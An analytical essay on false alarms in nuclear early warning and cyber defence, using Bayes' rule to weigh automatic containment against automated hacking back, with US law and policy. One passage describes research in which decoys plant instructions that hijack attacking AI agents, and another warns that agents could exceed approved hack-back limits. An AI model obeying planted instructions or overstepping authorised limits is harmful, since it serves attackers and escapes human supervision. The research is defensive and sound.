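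These results fit the Patriot crews better than the missile warning officers, and practice may be part of the reason. American warning officers dealt with thousands of harmless detections a year and knew that none had ever been an attack, while the Army had left Patriot crews with what Hawley calls naïve trust in the system. The Army had also cut the crews' training after the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, regardless of the rules on human control.

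Hawley is pessimistic about supervision in general because people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. An Army general described the Patriot crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army now teaches operators to question the system's classifications, but errors like those of 2003 still appeared in later tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

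### Did the human safeguards work?

Harold Brown told Carter in 1980 to expect more false alerts. He also promised that human safeguards would leave "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". Hart and Goldwater wrote that the total system had in a real sense "worked properly", because people had corrected the electronic errors. Even Borning, who worried a good deal about computers in nuclear command, thought the country had been nowhere near launching its missiles.

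Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, rejected this optimism in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He treated the alarms as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly. In the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the alarms were symptoms of deeper faults in the command system. Officials blamed a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape, told themselves the system was foolproof, and so failed to learn. Sagan also thought the outcome could have been worse if an alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

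The records support Sagan's view that the military hid and repeated its errors. Test data reached the live warning system again within four months of the November alarm. Sagan also found an earlier case from 28 October 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis. Radar operators in New Jersey were running a test tape of a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they reported a missile heading for Tampa. NORAD learned that the report was false when nothing exploded. For decades, few people outside the military knew about such episodes.

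Officials were also careless in explaining the 1979 alarm. The State Department told NATO allies that NORAD's fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but Sagan showed there had been no such alert. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote at the time that false alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" about them disturbed him.

Brown's defenders can answer that the organisation did learn, if slowly. NORAD launched no fighters in June 1980, and officers settled the second long alarm that month much faster than the first. Sagan's point about a crisis is also harder to prove than his point about repetition. The Tampa report came during the Cuban missile crisis, and Petrov's alarm came during another very tense period, in 1983. Chatham House argues that this tension made an American attack seem more credible, but Petrov still called the alarm false.

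Two lucky outcomes are little reassurance, and a crisis can weaken several of the conditions at once. Borning expected that in a crisis officers would be less ready to blame the computer and leaders would judge worse under pressure. Unrelated reports can also seem to confirm one another. On one night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis, American commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet on the move. The jets were swans, and the other reports also had innocent explanations. An officer who checked one of those reports against the other three would have become more confident that an attack was under way when it was not.

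The shootdowns strengthen Sagan's case more than anything in the nuclear record does. All of them happened during fighting or within hours of it, when crews were expecting an attack. The officials were right that people prevented disaster in 1979 and 1980, but those alarms came in peacetime, so they are poor evidence that the same safeguards would work in a war.

### The alarms that nobody can study

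To learn which conditions matter, researchers would normally compare the false alarms that people caught with the ones they missed, but there are no missed nuclear false alarms to study. Any feature that all the known alarms share will therefore look like a reason they ended harmlessly, even if it made no difference.

The fact that no false alarm has led to a launch is also only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose there have been ten serious alarms. If each had a 10 per cent chance of ending in a launch, the chance of getting through all ten without one was about 35 per cent (0.9^10). If each had a 1 per cent chance, it was about 90 per cent. Ten harmless alarms are therefore less than three times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one.

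A nuclear war would also have reduced the number of people able to study the record. If a war would leave no historians, every historian will find a past without nuclear war, however high the risk was. A war in 1980 would probably have left some historians, so the absence of nuclear war is some evidence that the risk was low, but weaker evidence than the arithmetic suggests.

The record of shootdowns has the opposite bias, because investigators study the errors that killed people. Nobody has counted how often a Patriot crew saw a false track and ignored it. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times in 2003, so even a very small failure rate could have produced two shootdowns. Four airliners left Tehran shortly before flight 752, and nobody fired at them. The cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how likely a disaster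 is when a given condition is missing.

The shootdowns do help with the two conditions that never varied among the nuclear alarms: an outside judge and a reversible first step. In every shootdown, the people who fired did so without agreement from anyone outside their own chain of command, and no reversible step stopped them from firing. This fits the idea that both conditions matter. But most of the crews also had only a minute or so, and a crew with so little time will usually lack both. The Vincennes is the main exception. Its crew had several minutes and still misread a screen that was correct.

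## How certain must a warning be before it is acted on?

American officers held thousands of missile display conferences in 1979 and early 1980, and none followed a real attack. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, gives NORAD's figures for seven years.

| Year | Routine conferences | Possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
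| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

In total, officers assessed 999 possible threats, called the next level of conference six times and found no attack. The number of possible threats rose almost sixfold, but Marsh did not think the system was getting worse. NORAD had more sensitive sensors, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a conference.

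This record sets only a loose upper limit on the chance that any one warning was real. If an average of 1 in 333 possible threats had been real attacks, there would still have been a 5 per cent chance of finding none in 999. To judge a particular warning more precisely, an officer also needs to know how likely an attack was beforehand and how often the sensors make mistakes.

### What one warning is worth

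Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack starting in any given ten minutes is 1 in 10 million, or about half a per cent a year. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks. In ten minutes without an attack, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm, or about five a year. Over 10 million ten-minute periods, there would be about one attack and 1,000 false alarms. When an officer sees an alarm, the chance that it is real is therefore about 0.1 per cent, even though the sensor is hardly ever wrong.

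Bayes' rule does the same calculation for any set of numbers. Write A for an attack, N for no attack and W for a warning. The probability of an attack given the warning, P(A|W), equals P(W|A) × P(A) / P(W). The probability of no attack given the warning equals P(W|N) × P(N) / P(W). Dividing the first by the second cancels P(W) and leaves:

P(A|W) / P(N|W) = (P(A) / P(N)) × (P(W|A) / P(W|N))

The odds of an attack after a warning are the odds beforehand (the prior odds) multiplied by how many times more likely the warning is during an attack than at other times. In the example, that multiplier is 0.99 / 0.0001, or 9,900, so prior odds of 1 in 10 million become odds of about 1 in 1,000.

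The certainty a warning system reports can be very different from the probability of an attack. According to Borning, when a radar picked up the moon in October 1960, the warning system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Nobody had thought about the moon when specifying the system. At best, such a figure describes how well the signal fits an attack compared with the other causes the designers considered.

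### Two sensors, and the faults they share

If a second sensor with the same error rates also reports the attack, and the two never fail for the same reason, the officer can multiply the odds by 9,900 again. The odds are then almost 10 to 1 in favour of an attack, a probability of about 91 per cent.

Now suppose that 1 per cent of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that also affects the second, such as a fault in a computer that handles data from both. The second sensor will then confirm about 1 in 100 of the first one's false alarms instead of 1 in 10,000, so its warning multiplies the odds by only 98, and confidence falls from 91 per cent to 8.8 per cent. Even a second sensor that never raised a false alarm of its own would increase confidence only to 8.9 per cent, because nearly all the remaining errors come from the shared fault.

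Marsh's main result depends heavily on how much evidence a president would require before launching. She counted six false alarms in six years, or one a year, although one of the six began with a real Soviet training launch in March 1980. She calculated that if a president would launch on evidence from one kind of sensor, the expected wait for an accidental nuclear war could be as short as one year. If he required satellites and radar to agree, two false alarms would have to overlap for at least three minutes. For a missile with a 30-minute flight, the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. If the alarms are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 19,500, so Marsh put the expected wait at more than 19,000 years.

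If 1 per cent of the false alarms affected both kinds of sensor, the wait would be about a century. Alarms with a common cause are also more likely to show the missiles heading for the same places, which Marsh made a condition for believing them. Her figure of 19,000 years therefore results mainly from assuming that the sensors fail independently.

### Why a crisis makes the same alarm more dangerous

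An attack is more likely in a crisis, so an officer should start from a higher prior probability. This table repeats the calculation with the same sensors and different priors.

| Chance of an attack in ten minutes | One sensor | Two sensors, 1% of false alarms shared | Two independent sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 99% | 99.99% |

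The sensors raise false alarms equally often in all three rows, but an alarm that an officer could safely dismiss in the top row means a 50 percent chance of an attack in the bottom row. Even if he judges that chance correctly, half of such alarms will be false. If he overestimates how likely an attack is, more than half of the alarms he gives even odds will be false.

NORAD's rules made a false "high-confidence" warning more likely in a crisis. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's finding that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence about whether an attack was likely. Positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence warning, so if intelligence already suggested an attack was likely, a single false alarm from satellites or radars could produce one.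 NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable a sensor, and in a crisis it was prepared to count an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack.

It is hard to justify giving a crisis the same weight as a sensor's warning. In the example, that would mean the crisis multiplied the odds of attack by 9,900. There would then be roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack every ten minutes, and little more than a 1 per cent chance of getting through a month without one. The real sensors may have been much less reliable than those in the example. If so, the rule overstated the crisis less, but agreement between two sensors was also weaker evidence of an attack.

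Borning pointed out that a government adopting launch on warning would almost certainly switch it on only during a crisis, because nobody fully trusts the warning system. The government would then be relying on that system when caution mattered most.

### How likely is an accidental nuclear war?

*Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) used NORAD's data to estimate that, if the superpowers adopted launch on warning, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50 per cent chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. A leader could still refuse to launch, so the chance of war could be lower. As Barrett and colleagues note, the estimate also leaves out how often such crises happen.

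In this kind of model, the danger comes from alarms that officers cannot resolve before the time to decide runs out. A rough calculation shows how much the risk depends on that time. In 1983 NORAD assessed 255 possible threats, or about 21 every 30 days. Suppose officers take 3.5 minutes on average to resolve each one, the most likely value in the *Appendix and Supplement* to Barrett and colleagues' article. Suppose also that the times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short but a few are long. If leaders have 12 minutes to decide, there is about a 49 per cent chance that at least one alarm in a 30-day period will still be unresolved when time runs out. If they have 20 minutes, the chance is about 7 per cent.

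Barrett and colleagues estimated the annual probability that the United States or Russia would launch because of a mistaken warning. They built a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a disaster, and ran it 10,000 times with different inputs. They took the false alarm rates from NORAD's 1977–83 figures and assumed that Russia's system worked much like America's. They thought the most likely rate of crises was one every 50 years, and that each would last 13 to 30 days.

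| Assumption | Mean, per year | Median, per year | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm times as well as in a crisis | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders might launch only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The top of the second range is 5,000 times the bottom, and Barrett and colleagues advise readers to focus more on ranges and trends than on particular values.

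The weakest inputs concern what leaders would do if a false alarm reached them. For a crisis, the appendix treats every probability of launching from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, which averages 50 per cent. For calm times the average is a third, based on one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, when Yeltsin did not launch. But Podvig doubts that Yeltsin opened his nuclear briefcase during that alarm. Without this case, the average for calm times would rise to 50 per cent, so removing a near miss from the record would increase the estimated risk. This happens because the estimates start from almost no prior knowledge, and it suggests that the averages are too high. Barrett and colleagues accept that some inputs are probably too high, but add that their model leaves out many other ways a war could start.

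The absence of war rules out only very high estimates of the risk. Barrett and colleagues calculate that the 37 years without war after 1975 exclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only an annual risk above 8 per cent.

The model is more useful for comparing policies, because the same guesses apply to each. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other was doing so, the median risk in the first row would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. False alarms would be just as frequent, but officers would have more time to resolve them.

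### When is it worth acting?

How sure a decision-maker needs to be also depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023) describes four possible outcomes of a nuclear warning, depending on whether the warning is real and whether the president launches in response. The two to avoid are launching on a false warning and failing to launch on a real one.

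Let F be the cost of acting on a false alarm, D the cost of waiting when the attack is real, and p the probability that it is real. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and waiting has an expected cost of p × D. Acting is better when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when p is above a threshold:

p* = F / (F + D)

D is the extra harm caused by waiting, not the harm done by the attack. Missiles already in flight will land whether or not the president retaliates, so D includes only the loss of what a later response could no longer achieve.

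If F is 100 and D is 1, the threshold is about 99 per cent. Nuclear retaliation by a country with safe submarines is like this, because a mistaken launch starts a nuclear war, while a country that waits can still retaliate later. Even if two fully independent sensors reported an attack, the probability that it was real would be 91 per cent in ordinary times, which is too low to justify launching. If F is 1 and D is 100, the threshold is about 1 per cent. Disconnecting an office laptop is closer to this case, since an intruder might otherwise reach the whole network.

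If a single sensor's warning has a 0.1 per cent chance of being real, it would justify a step only if waiting during a real attack did about 1,000 times as much harm as acting needlessly. SAC's decision to start its bombers' engines could meet even that test, because a false alarm wasted fuel and sleep, while SAC might have lost the bombers by waiting during a real attack.

These results favour quick containment and slow retaliation, but different assumptions could reverse them. A leader who expects to lose most of his weapons, or the ability to give orders, will set D much higher. The threshold for retaliating falls to 50 per cent if D equals F, and to 9 per cent if D is ten times F. Falcone and colleagues argue that American leaders need not feel this pressure, citing simulations in which hundreds of silo missiles survive a first strike.

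Falcone and colleagues also support a proposal called "decide under attack" by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former NORAD commander. The president would order a delayed strike and could cancel it if the warning proved false. If the attack was real and killed him, the order would still stand. This makes waiting less risky, but F stays small only if the president can get a cancellation through. Falcone and colleagues concede that an adversary might fake a convincing attack to provoke the order and then cut communications, though they expect alternative channels and the delay to help.

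The formula also leaves out deterrence, because it covers only the decision made after a warning arrives. If a reputation for launching quickly discourages attacks, as Harold Brown argued in 1970, that benefit should count when choosing a policy, even though it doesn't help a president who has already received a warning.

Containment can also do harm. Disconnecting a hospital's patient records could do more damage than the intruder would have done. An attacker who learns the rule could also set off alarms on purpose to get the defender to shut down its own network. With hack-back, p has to be the probability that the attack is real *and* that the target is responsible. Forged evidence can make that probability seem much higher than it is.

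Finally, the formula assumes that the choice is to act immediately or not at all, but a short wait may bring better evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a 2008 study, proposes "waiting-time policies" instead of acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. Similarly, with a missile warning, it can be worth waiting another minute even when confidence is above the threshold, if radar is about to confirm or rule out the attack and the delay would do little harm.

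### The same arithmetic in cyber defence

Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied Bayes' rule to a small hypothetical computer network that produces a million log records a day. The network suffers two intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in ten records, so only 20 of the million records are signs of an intrusion. If a detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about 66 per cent of its alarms are real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70 per cent, the figure is 58 per cent. If the detector wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless records, at most about 2 per cent of its alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms at that rate.

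Axelsson compared the target of 1 in 100,000 with published tests. Several detectors missed it by a factor of 10 to 1,000, although some came close. The model was simple, covering only one kind of intrusion and using assumed rates. No experiments had measured how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, so Axelsson relied on research from places such as power stations and paper mills.

Security teams face the same problem. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a study by Yang and colleagues of a security operations centre, where analysts monitor networks for attacks. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01 per cent were true attacks, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. Another 27 per cent were failed attempts, and 49 per cent correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business reason. Most of the alerts were therefore triggered by real events, like the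 warning of the Soviet training launch in March 1980, rather than by detector errors.

When 0.01 per cent of alerts are real, responding automatically to every alert makes sense only if waiting during a real attack does at least 10,000 times as much harm as a needless response. Even disconnecting a laptop might not meet that threshold. The case for quick containment therefore applies to alerts that other evidence has already made more credible.

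Filtering can help a great deal. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that looks for security threats involving companies' AI agents and sends suspicious sessions to human analysts. The analysts judged 34 per cent of the alerts to be real threats and 49 per cent to be false. The other 17 per cent correctly detected the activity they were meant to, but it was harmless and came mainly from the company's own security testers. At 34 per cent, containment is worthwhile if waiting on a real threat does about twice as much harm as acting needlessly. The two sets of figures come from different organisations and kinds of threat, so the gap between them does not measure how well the filter works.

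A filter can also discard real attacks, and those are hard to count. The security centre described in *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) generated about 30 million alerts over 390 days. Based on its dealings with customers, the centre said it had reported every incident it was supposed to catch, but it could not have known about intrusions that neither it nor its customers noticed.

A human check on each alert adds only limited certainty. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), experienced analysts recognise about 85 to 90 per cent of real attacks and correctly dismiss 70 to 80 per cent of false alarms. By Bayes' rule, an analyst's verdict that an attack is real multiplies the odds of a real attack by only about 3 to 4.5, compared with 9,900 for a sensor in the missile example. *SIR-Bench* also assumes that a false alarm wastes time but does no direct security harm. That assumption is reasonable when the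 response is to investigate, but not when software acts on the alert.

Many alerts do not even get this check. SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), sponsored by the company TandemTrace, argues for using AI alongside analysts. It cites a survey in which two-thirds of security teams could not keep up with their alerts, and nearly half of all alerts went uninvestigated. It also calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need almost 94 full-time analysts to spend ten minutes on each.

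## What is automatic hacking back, and has anyone done it?

Automatic hacking back is a cyber counterattack that goes ahead without anyone approving it after the alarm. It is the most extreme form of automated response, which can range from dropping one connection to wiping someone else's hard drive. Security teams that leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated have an obvious reason to let software respond for them. There is no good public evidence that any government or company routinely hacks back automatically, but a few programs have come close enough to suggest what might go wrong.

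### From blocking traffic to breaking in

| Response | Typical trigger | What it changes | Reversible? | Who bears an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking traffic or isolating a computer | A suspicious login or program | The defender's own network | Usually | The defender's staff and customers |
| Setting decoys | Somebody opens a fake file or server | Very little, apart from wasting an intruder's time | Yes | A curious employee or a hired tester |
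| Tracking | Somebody opens a marked file elsewhere | The other computer reveals its address | No, but it does little damage | Whoever has the file |
| Entering an outside computer to look | Evidence linking it to an attack | Settings or software on that computer | Partly | The computer's owner |
| Damaging an outside computer | Evidence linking it to an attack | Data or services on that computer | Often not | The owner and anyone who relies on it |

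Mistakes in blocking and decoys mostly harm the defenders themselves, so they have a reason to fix an oversensitive alarm. When their software damages an outside computer, someone else is harmed, and the defenders may never find out. The main legal distinction is similar. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, separates monitoring and blocking, which organisations lawfully do on their own networks, from acting on someone else's network.

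Spying on a computer and damaging it are harder to separate than the table suggests. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum, defines a "cyber surveillance operation" broadly enough to include some temporary disruption of the computer under surveillance. Spies can also damage systems by accident. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked National Security Agency (NSA) secrets in 2013, said the agency tried to hack a major Syrian internet router in 2012 and disabled it by mistake. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* reports that this temporarily crippled internet access in Syria during its civil war.

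Defenders can respond to an attacking AI agent in a new way, because the agent reads whatever the target computer sends back and may treat text planted there as instructions. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese built decoys that exploit this weakness. The milder version keeps the agent busy with pointless work, and the stronger one gets it to give the defender access to its operator's computer. Their system worked more than 95 per cent of the time against the agents they tested, though developers have since worked to make models ignore planted instructions.

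The milder version is an ordinary decoy. The stronger version is hack-back, even though the attacker's own software carries it out. It spares the defender from tracing the attack through a chain of other computers, because the agent leads back to wherever it is running. But that may be somebody else's computer that the attacker has hijacked.

### The closest cases

In 1998, the Pentagon did something like automatic hacking back. Protesters were using a program that made their browsers reload the Pentagon's website over and over, and the site responded by sending those browsers a small program that made them crash, according to *Wired*'s reporting at the time. This was about as safe as hacking back can be, because the code went only to browsers that were making the requests, and a protester could fix the problem by restarting.

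MonsterMind would have gone much further, if Snowden described it correctly. He told *Wired* in 2014 that the NSA was developing software that would watch internet traffic for signs of a foreign cyberattack and could fire back without human involvement. He objected that attackers often work through computers in other countries, so someone in China could make an attack look Russian, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital". He also thought the system would need access to virtually all private communications entering the United States from abroad.

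The evidence for MonsterMind is thin. The Christian Science Monitor attributes the story to *Wired*'s interviews with Snowden, and notes that the magazine described the programme as "in the works". SecurityWeek attributes it to a leaked document, but says only that *Wired* had reviewed "some of the leaked documents", which may not have included one about MonsterMind. Nobody seems to have published such a document, and the NSA declined to discuss specifics, so it is unclear whether the agency ever finished the system, or whether "fire back" meant damaging a foreign computer or something milder. Snowden's objection is a good one whatever the NSA built, but MonsterMind cannot count as a known case of automatic retaliation.

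### Welchia, the worm that tried to help

Welchia did enter other people's computers. In August 2003 a worm called Blaster was copying itself from one computer to the next through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. About a week later an unknown author released Welchia, which could break in through the same flaw. It looked for Blaster's program file and deleted it, according to InternetNews' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*, and tried to install Microsoft's repair for the flaw. Vincent Weafer of the security company Symantec warned that Welchia had a second way in, so even computers with the repair were at risk.

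Welchia did most of its harm by flooding networks with traffic as it spread. It nearly halted web services on 50,000 Navy and Marine Corps computers, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). Captain Chris Christopher, who helped run that network, called it "an unintentional denial-of-service attack" in Nextgov/FCW's *Attack of the worms* (2003). It was the first serious shutdown in the network's short history. The State Department isolated six parts of its network, and its passport offices slowed down. The department later blamed Welchia for a shutdown too, according to ESJ's *State Department Blames Welchia Virus for Shutdown* (2003).

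The Navy had spent a month testing Microsoft's repair and was preparing to install it that same week. Its engineers tested the repair because a change that works on one computer can break another. Welchia's author skipped that testing for every computer the worm tried to repair. But the delay also left the Navy exposed. Christopher admitted that caution usually helps but "sometimes it penalizes you".

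Nicholas Weaver (2003), a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote two days after Welchia appeared that the Navy's troubles should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. That seems right for worms, but it is less clear how far the lesson applies to a single strike on a single server, which would not spread. Welchia also targeted victims or possible victims of an attack, not attackers.

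It did identify its targets fairly well, though. The computers it entered had a security flaw, and many had Blaster. Its author misjudged the side effects on networks that he or she could not see. A system that hacks back would have the same problem even with perfect attribution, since its designers would rarely know what else the attacker's server was running.

### How an antivirus program disabled its own customers

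On 21 April 2010 the security company McAfee sent out a routine update to its antivirus software's list of threats. The update caused the software to mistake svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run, for a virus. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a US government notice, reported the problem on computers running one version of Windows XP. The software blocked and quarantined the file, and the computers shut down, lost their network connections or restarted endlessly. McAfee estimated that the error affected 0.5 per cent of its corporate customers. eWEEK's *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach* lists police forces and hospitals among those affected.

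This was pure containment, and in principle it was reversible. Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file* explained how to install a correction and restore the file from quarantine. But many organisations had spread the update with a central tool that could reach all their computers at once. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* pointed out that this tool could not undo the damage because the affected computers had lost their network connections. Technicians had to repair many of them one at a time.

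SAC's alert crews could shut down their engines in June 1980 because the false alarm had not damaged the telephones or the aircraft. Similarly, a containment step is reversible only if it leaves intact whatever is needed to undo it. Scale also matters, because one faulty rule can cause an emergency by isolating every laptop in a hospital within minutes.

McAfee blamed a change in its quality assurance and offered to pay customers' reasonable expenses, according to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*. The customers knew who had caused the damage and could demand compensation. If a secret system wiped a foreign server, the server's owner would probably not know who was responsible or be able to demand compensation.

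### How fast do intruders move?

People who want more automation usually cite breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from the first computer to a second one, or to an account with more power. CrowdStrike, a security company, put the average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes in 2025. The fastest took 27 seconds, and CrowdStrike recorded intruders starting to steal data within four minutes. No analyst can investigate an alert and get permission to act on it in 27 seconds. Security specialist Yagub Rahimov warns that swarms of AI agents could make the problem worse (Sinkewicz, 2026, *AI expert warns 'machine-speed' cyberthreats may require faster defenses than human-led responses*).

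Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, disagrees with much of this in *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026). He argues that attackers automated their work long before generative AI. In 1988 the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours, and in 2003 the number of computers infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds. Breakout times were also falling before ChatGPT, and a language model is much slower than ordinary attack code.

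He thinks the delay on the defenders' side is mostly organisational. After an analyst confirms an alert, other departments may spend days discussing what to do. If the repair takes 30 minutes, an average human intruder will win even against an AI system that classifies alerts in a millisecond. Preparations made before an attack do not depend on a fast response. Defenders can store passwords where an intruder cannot read them, give every computer a different administrator password, and stop office computers from connecting to each other unless they need to.

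Despite his title, Hutchins favours some very fast automation. When a type of alert is rarely wrong, such as one for a program copying stored passwords, he wants software to cut off the computer and lock the account at once. An engineer can reconnect the computer later, but "you can't un-ransom a network". He objects to companies buying AI to judge many poor alerts instead of securing the network first. His position fits the arithmetic of false alarms, since a low false alarm rate makes it sensible to act without checking.

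flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* accepts these recommendations but objects to how he gets there. Hutchins treats CrowdStrike's breakout times as solid while doubting its figure of an 89 per cent rise in attacks by AI-enabled attackers, and both come from the same company's data on its own customers. The objection is fair, but the case for quick containment does not depend on whether the true average is 29 minutes or 50.

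Hutchins's evidence about AI attackers is already out of date, which is a bigger problem for his argument. He cited a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, took over a weak, undefended simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. He put the cost at $8,000 to $42,000 per success and concluded that criminals would do better to hire people. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that two newer OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for one of them. That network was hardened, so preparation alone did not stop the models. But nobody was defending it, and a setup error had given the models extra access, so the test does not show how they would do against a prepared network that also isolates computers automatically.

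### Does speed justify striking back?

Speed is a strong argument for automatic containment. Harm grows quickly while an intruder moves through a network, and disconnecting the first compromised computer can stop it. Damaging a server in another country often won't stop the harm, because malicious software already inside the network may keep encrypting files without further instructions. If the software does need instructions from that server, the defender can usually block the connection from its own side.

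Other arguments for hitting an outside machine quickly are stronger. Attackers abandon servers within days or hours, so a slow defender may miss the chance. A defender might also want to delete stolen files before the thief copies them elsewhere, although copying is so quick that the defender could never be sure this had worked. The most serious case is a server that controls attacks on many organisations at once, because disabling it would protect all of them, including small ones that cannot defend themselves.

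Even that case seldom calls for a response in seconds. If the attacks go on for days, investigators have time to find out what the server is and who owns it. The exception would be an attack about to do something irreversible, such as damaging a power station, where the operator could not disconnect the equipment. This is hard to rule out, but it is much narrower than the case that breakout times are supposed to prove. The defender would also need to know the right server in advance, and a person could usually have approved the plan then too.

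Companies that sell fast responses still allow time for some decisions. Mo Cashman of the security company Trellix told a conference in November 2026 that defenders must identify an AI-driven attack within 15 minutes. His timetable then allowed two hours to understand the threat, four hours for the decision stage and up to 72 hours to act, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI-powered hacking demands response within minutes, cybersecurity experts warn*. If software contains the intrusion first, a person has far more time to consider retaliation than a president would have after a missile warning.

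Backups and spare systems help in the same way as submarines that can survive a first strike, because an organisation that expects to recover loses less by waiting. In *AI Turns Familiar Cyberattacks Into a Race Against Time* (Townsend, 2026), IBM's Steve Wallin argues that the speed of AI-assisted attacks makes resilience and recovery more urgent. This is close to Hutchins's position, although Wallin is more worried about AI.

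### What American law allows

An American company that hacks back usually breaks the law, even if it correctly identifies its attacker. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans entering a computer without authorisation and, separately, intentionally damaging one. Lawfare warns that employees could go to federal prison. The Act exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence activity by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but has no general exception for victims defending themselves.

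Representative Tom Graves tried to exempt some hacking back from prosecution with his Active Cyber Defense Certainty bills of 2017 and 2019. Under certain conditions, a victim could have entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt the attack or recover stolen files. The victim would have had to notify the FBI first and could still have been sued. Both bills died in committee.

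Other members of Congress want to revive letters of marque, which governments once issued to let private ships attack their enemies. Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill in August 2025 that would allow such letters for security companies and even individuals. heise online's *Cyber pirates* reports that their targets could include state-backed groups. Congress had not acted on the bill as of Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits* (2026). Senator Mike Lee introduced a similar bill on 15 July 2026, with a House version from Representative Tim Burchett. *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026), from Lee's office, describes "digital privateers" who would raid criminals and foreign adversaries. An essay for Aspen Digital objects that private retaliation would fail because attackers are hard to identify,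 and that it would give America's adversaries licence to keep doing the same.

President Trump's August 2026 memorandum takes a more controlled route, setting up a programme in which private companies can spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. The memorandum leaves the anti-hacking law unchanged, so companies must work under a federal contract (NPR, *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals*, 2026). Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, think the programme relies on that law's exemption for law enforcement. No court has decided whether the exemption covers private companies.

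The programme has two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security. They must review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before a company acts, and they may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone or to amount to a use of force under international law. This puts a human in the loop and separates the people who judge the evidence from the company that wants to act on it. Automatic hacking back would break the rules. But one approval could cover many steps, and a company might use AI agents to carry them out. Cooper and Chertoff warn that an agent that exceeds the approved limits would be operating outside government supervision, and its company could be liable for the damage.

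Two features of the White House rules are less cautious. A company must stop if it finds that it has exceeded its approval, but all three examples of such a mistake involve Americans or computers in the United States, rather than, say, a foreign hospital. The rules also presume that a foreign group is not part of a government unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. They therefore favour action when evidence is missing, and a company could attack a foreign state's own hackers by mistake. Missile warning officers, by contrast, usually treated a lack of confirmation from a second sensor as a reason to wait.

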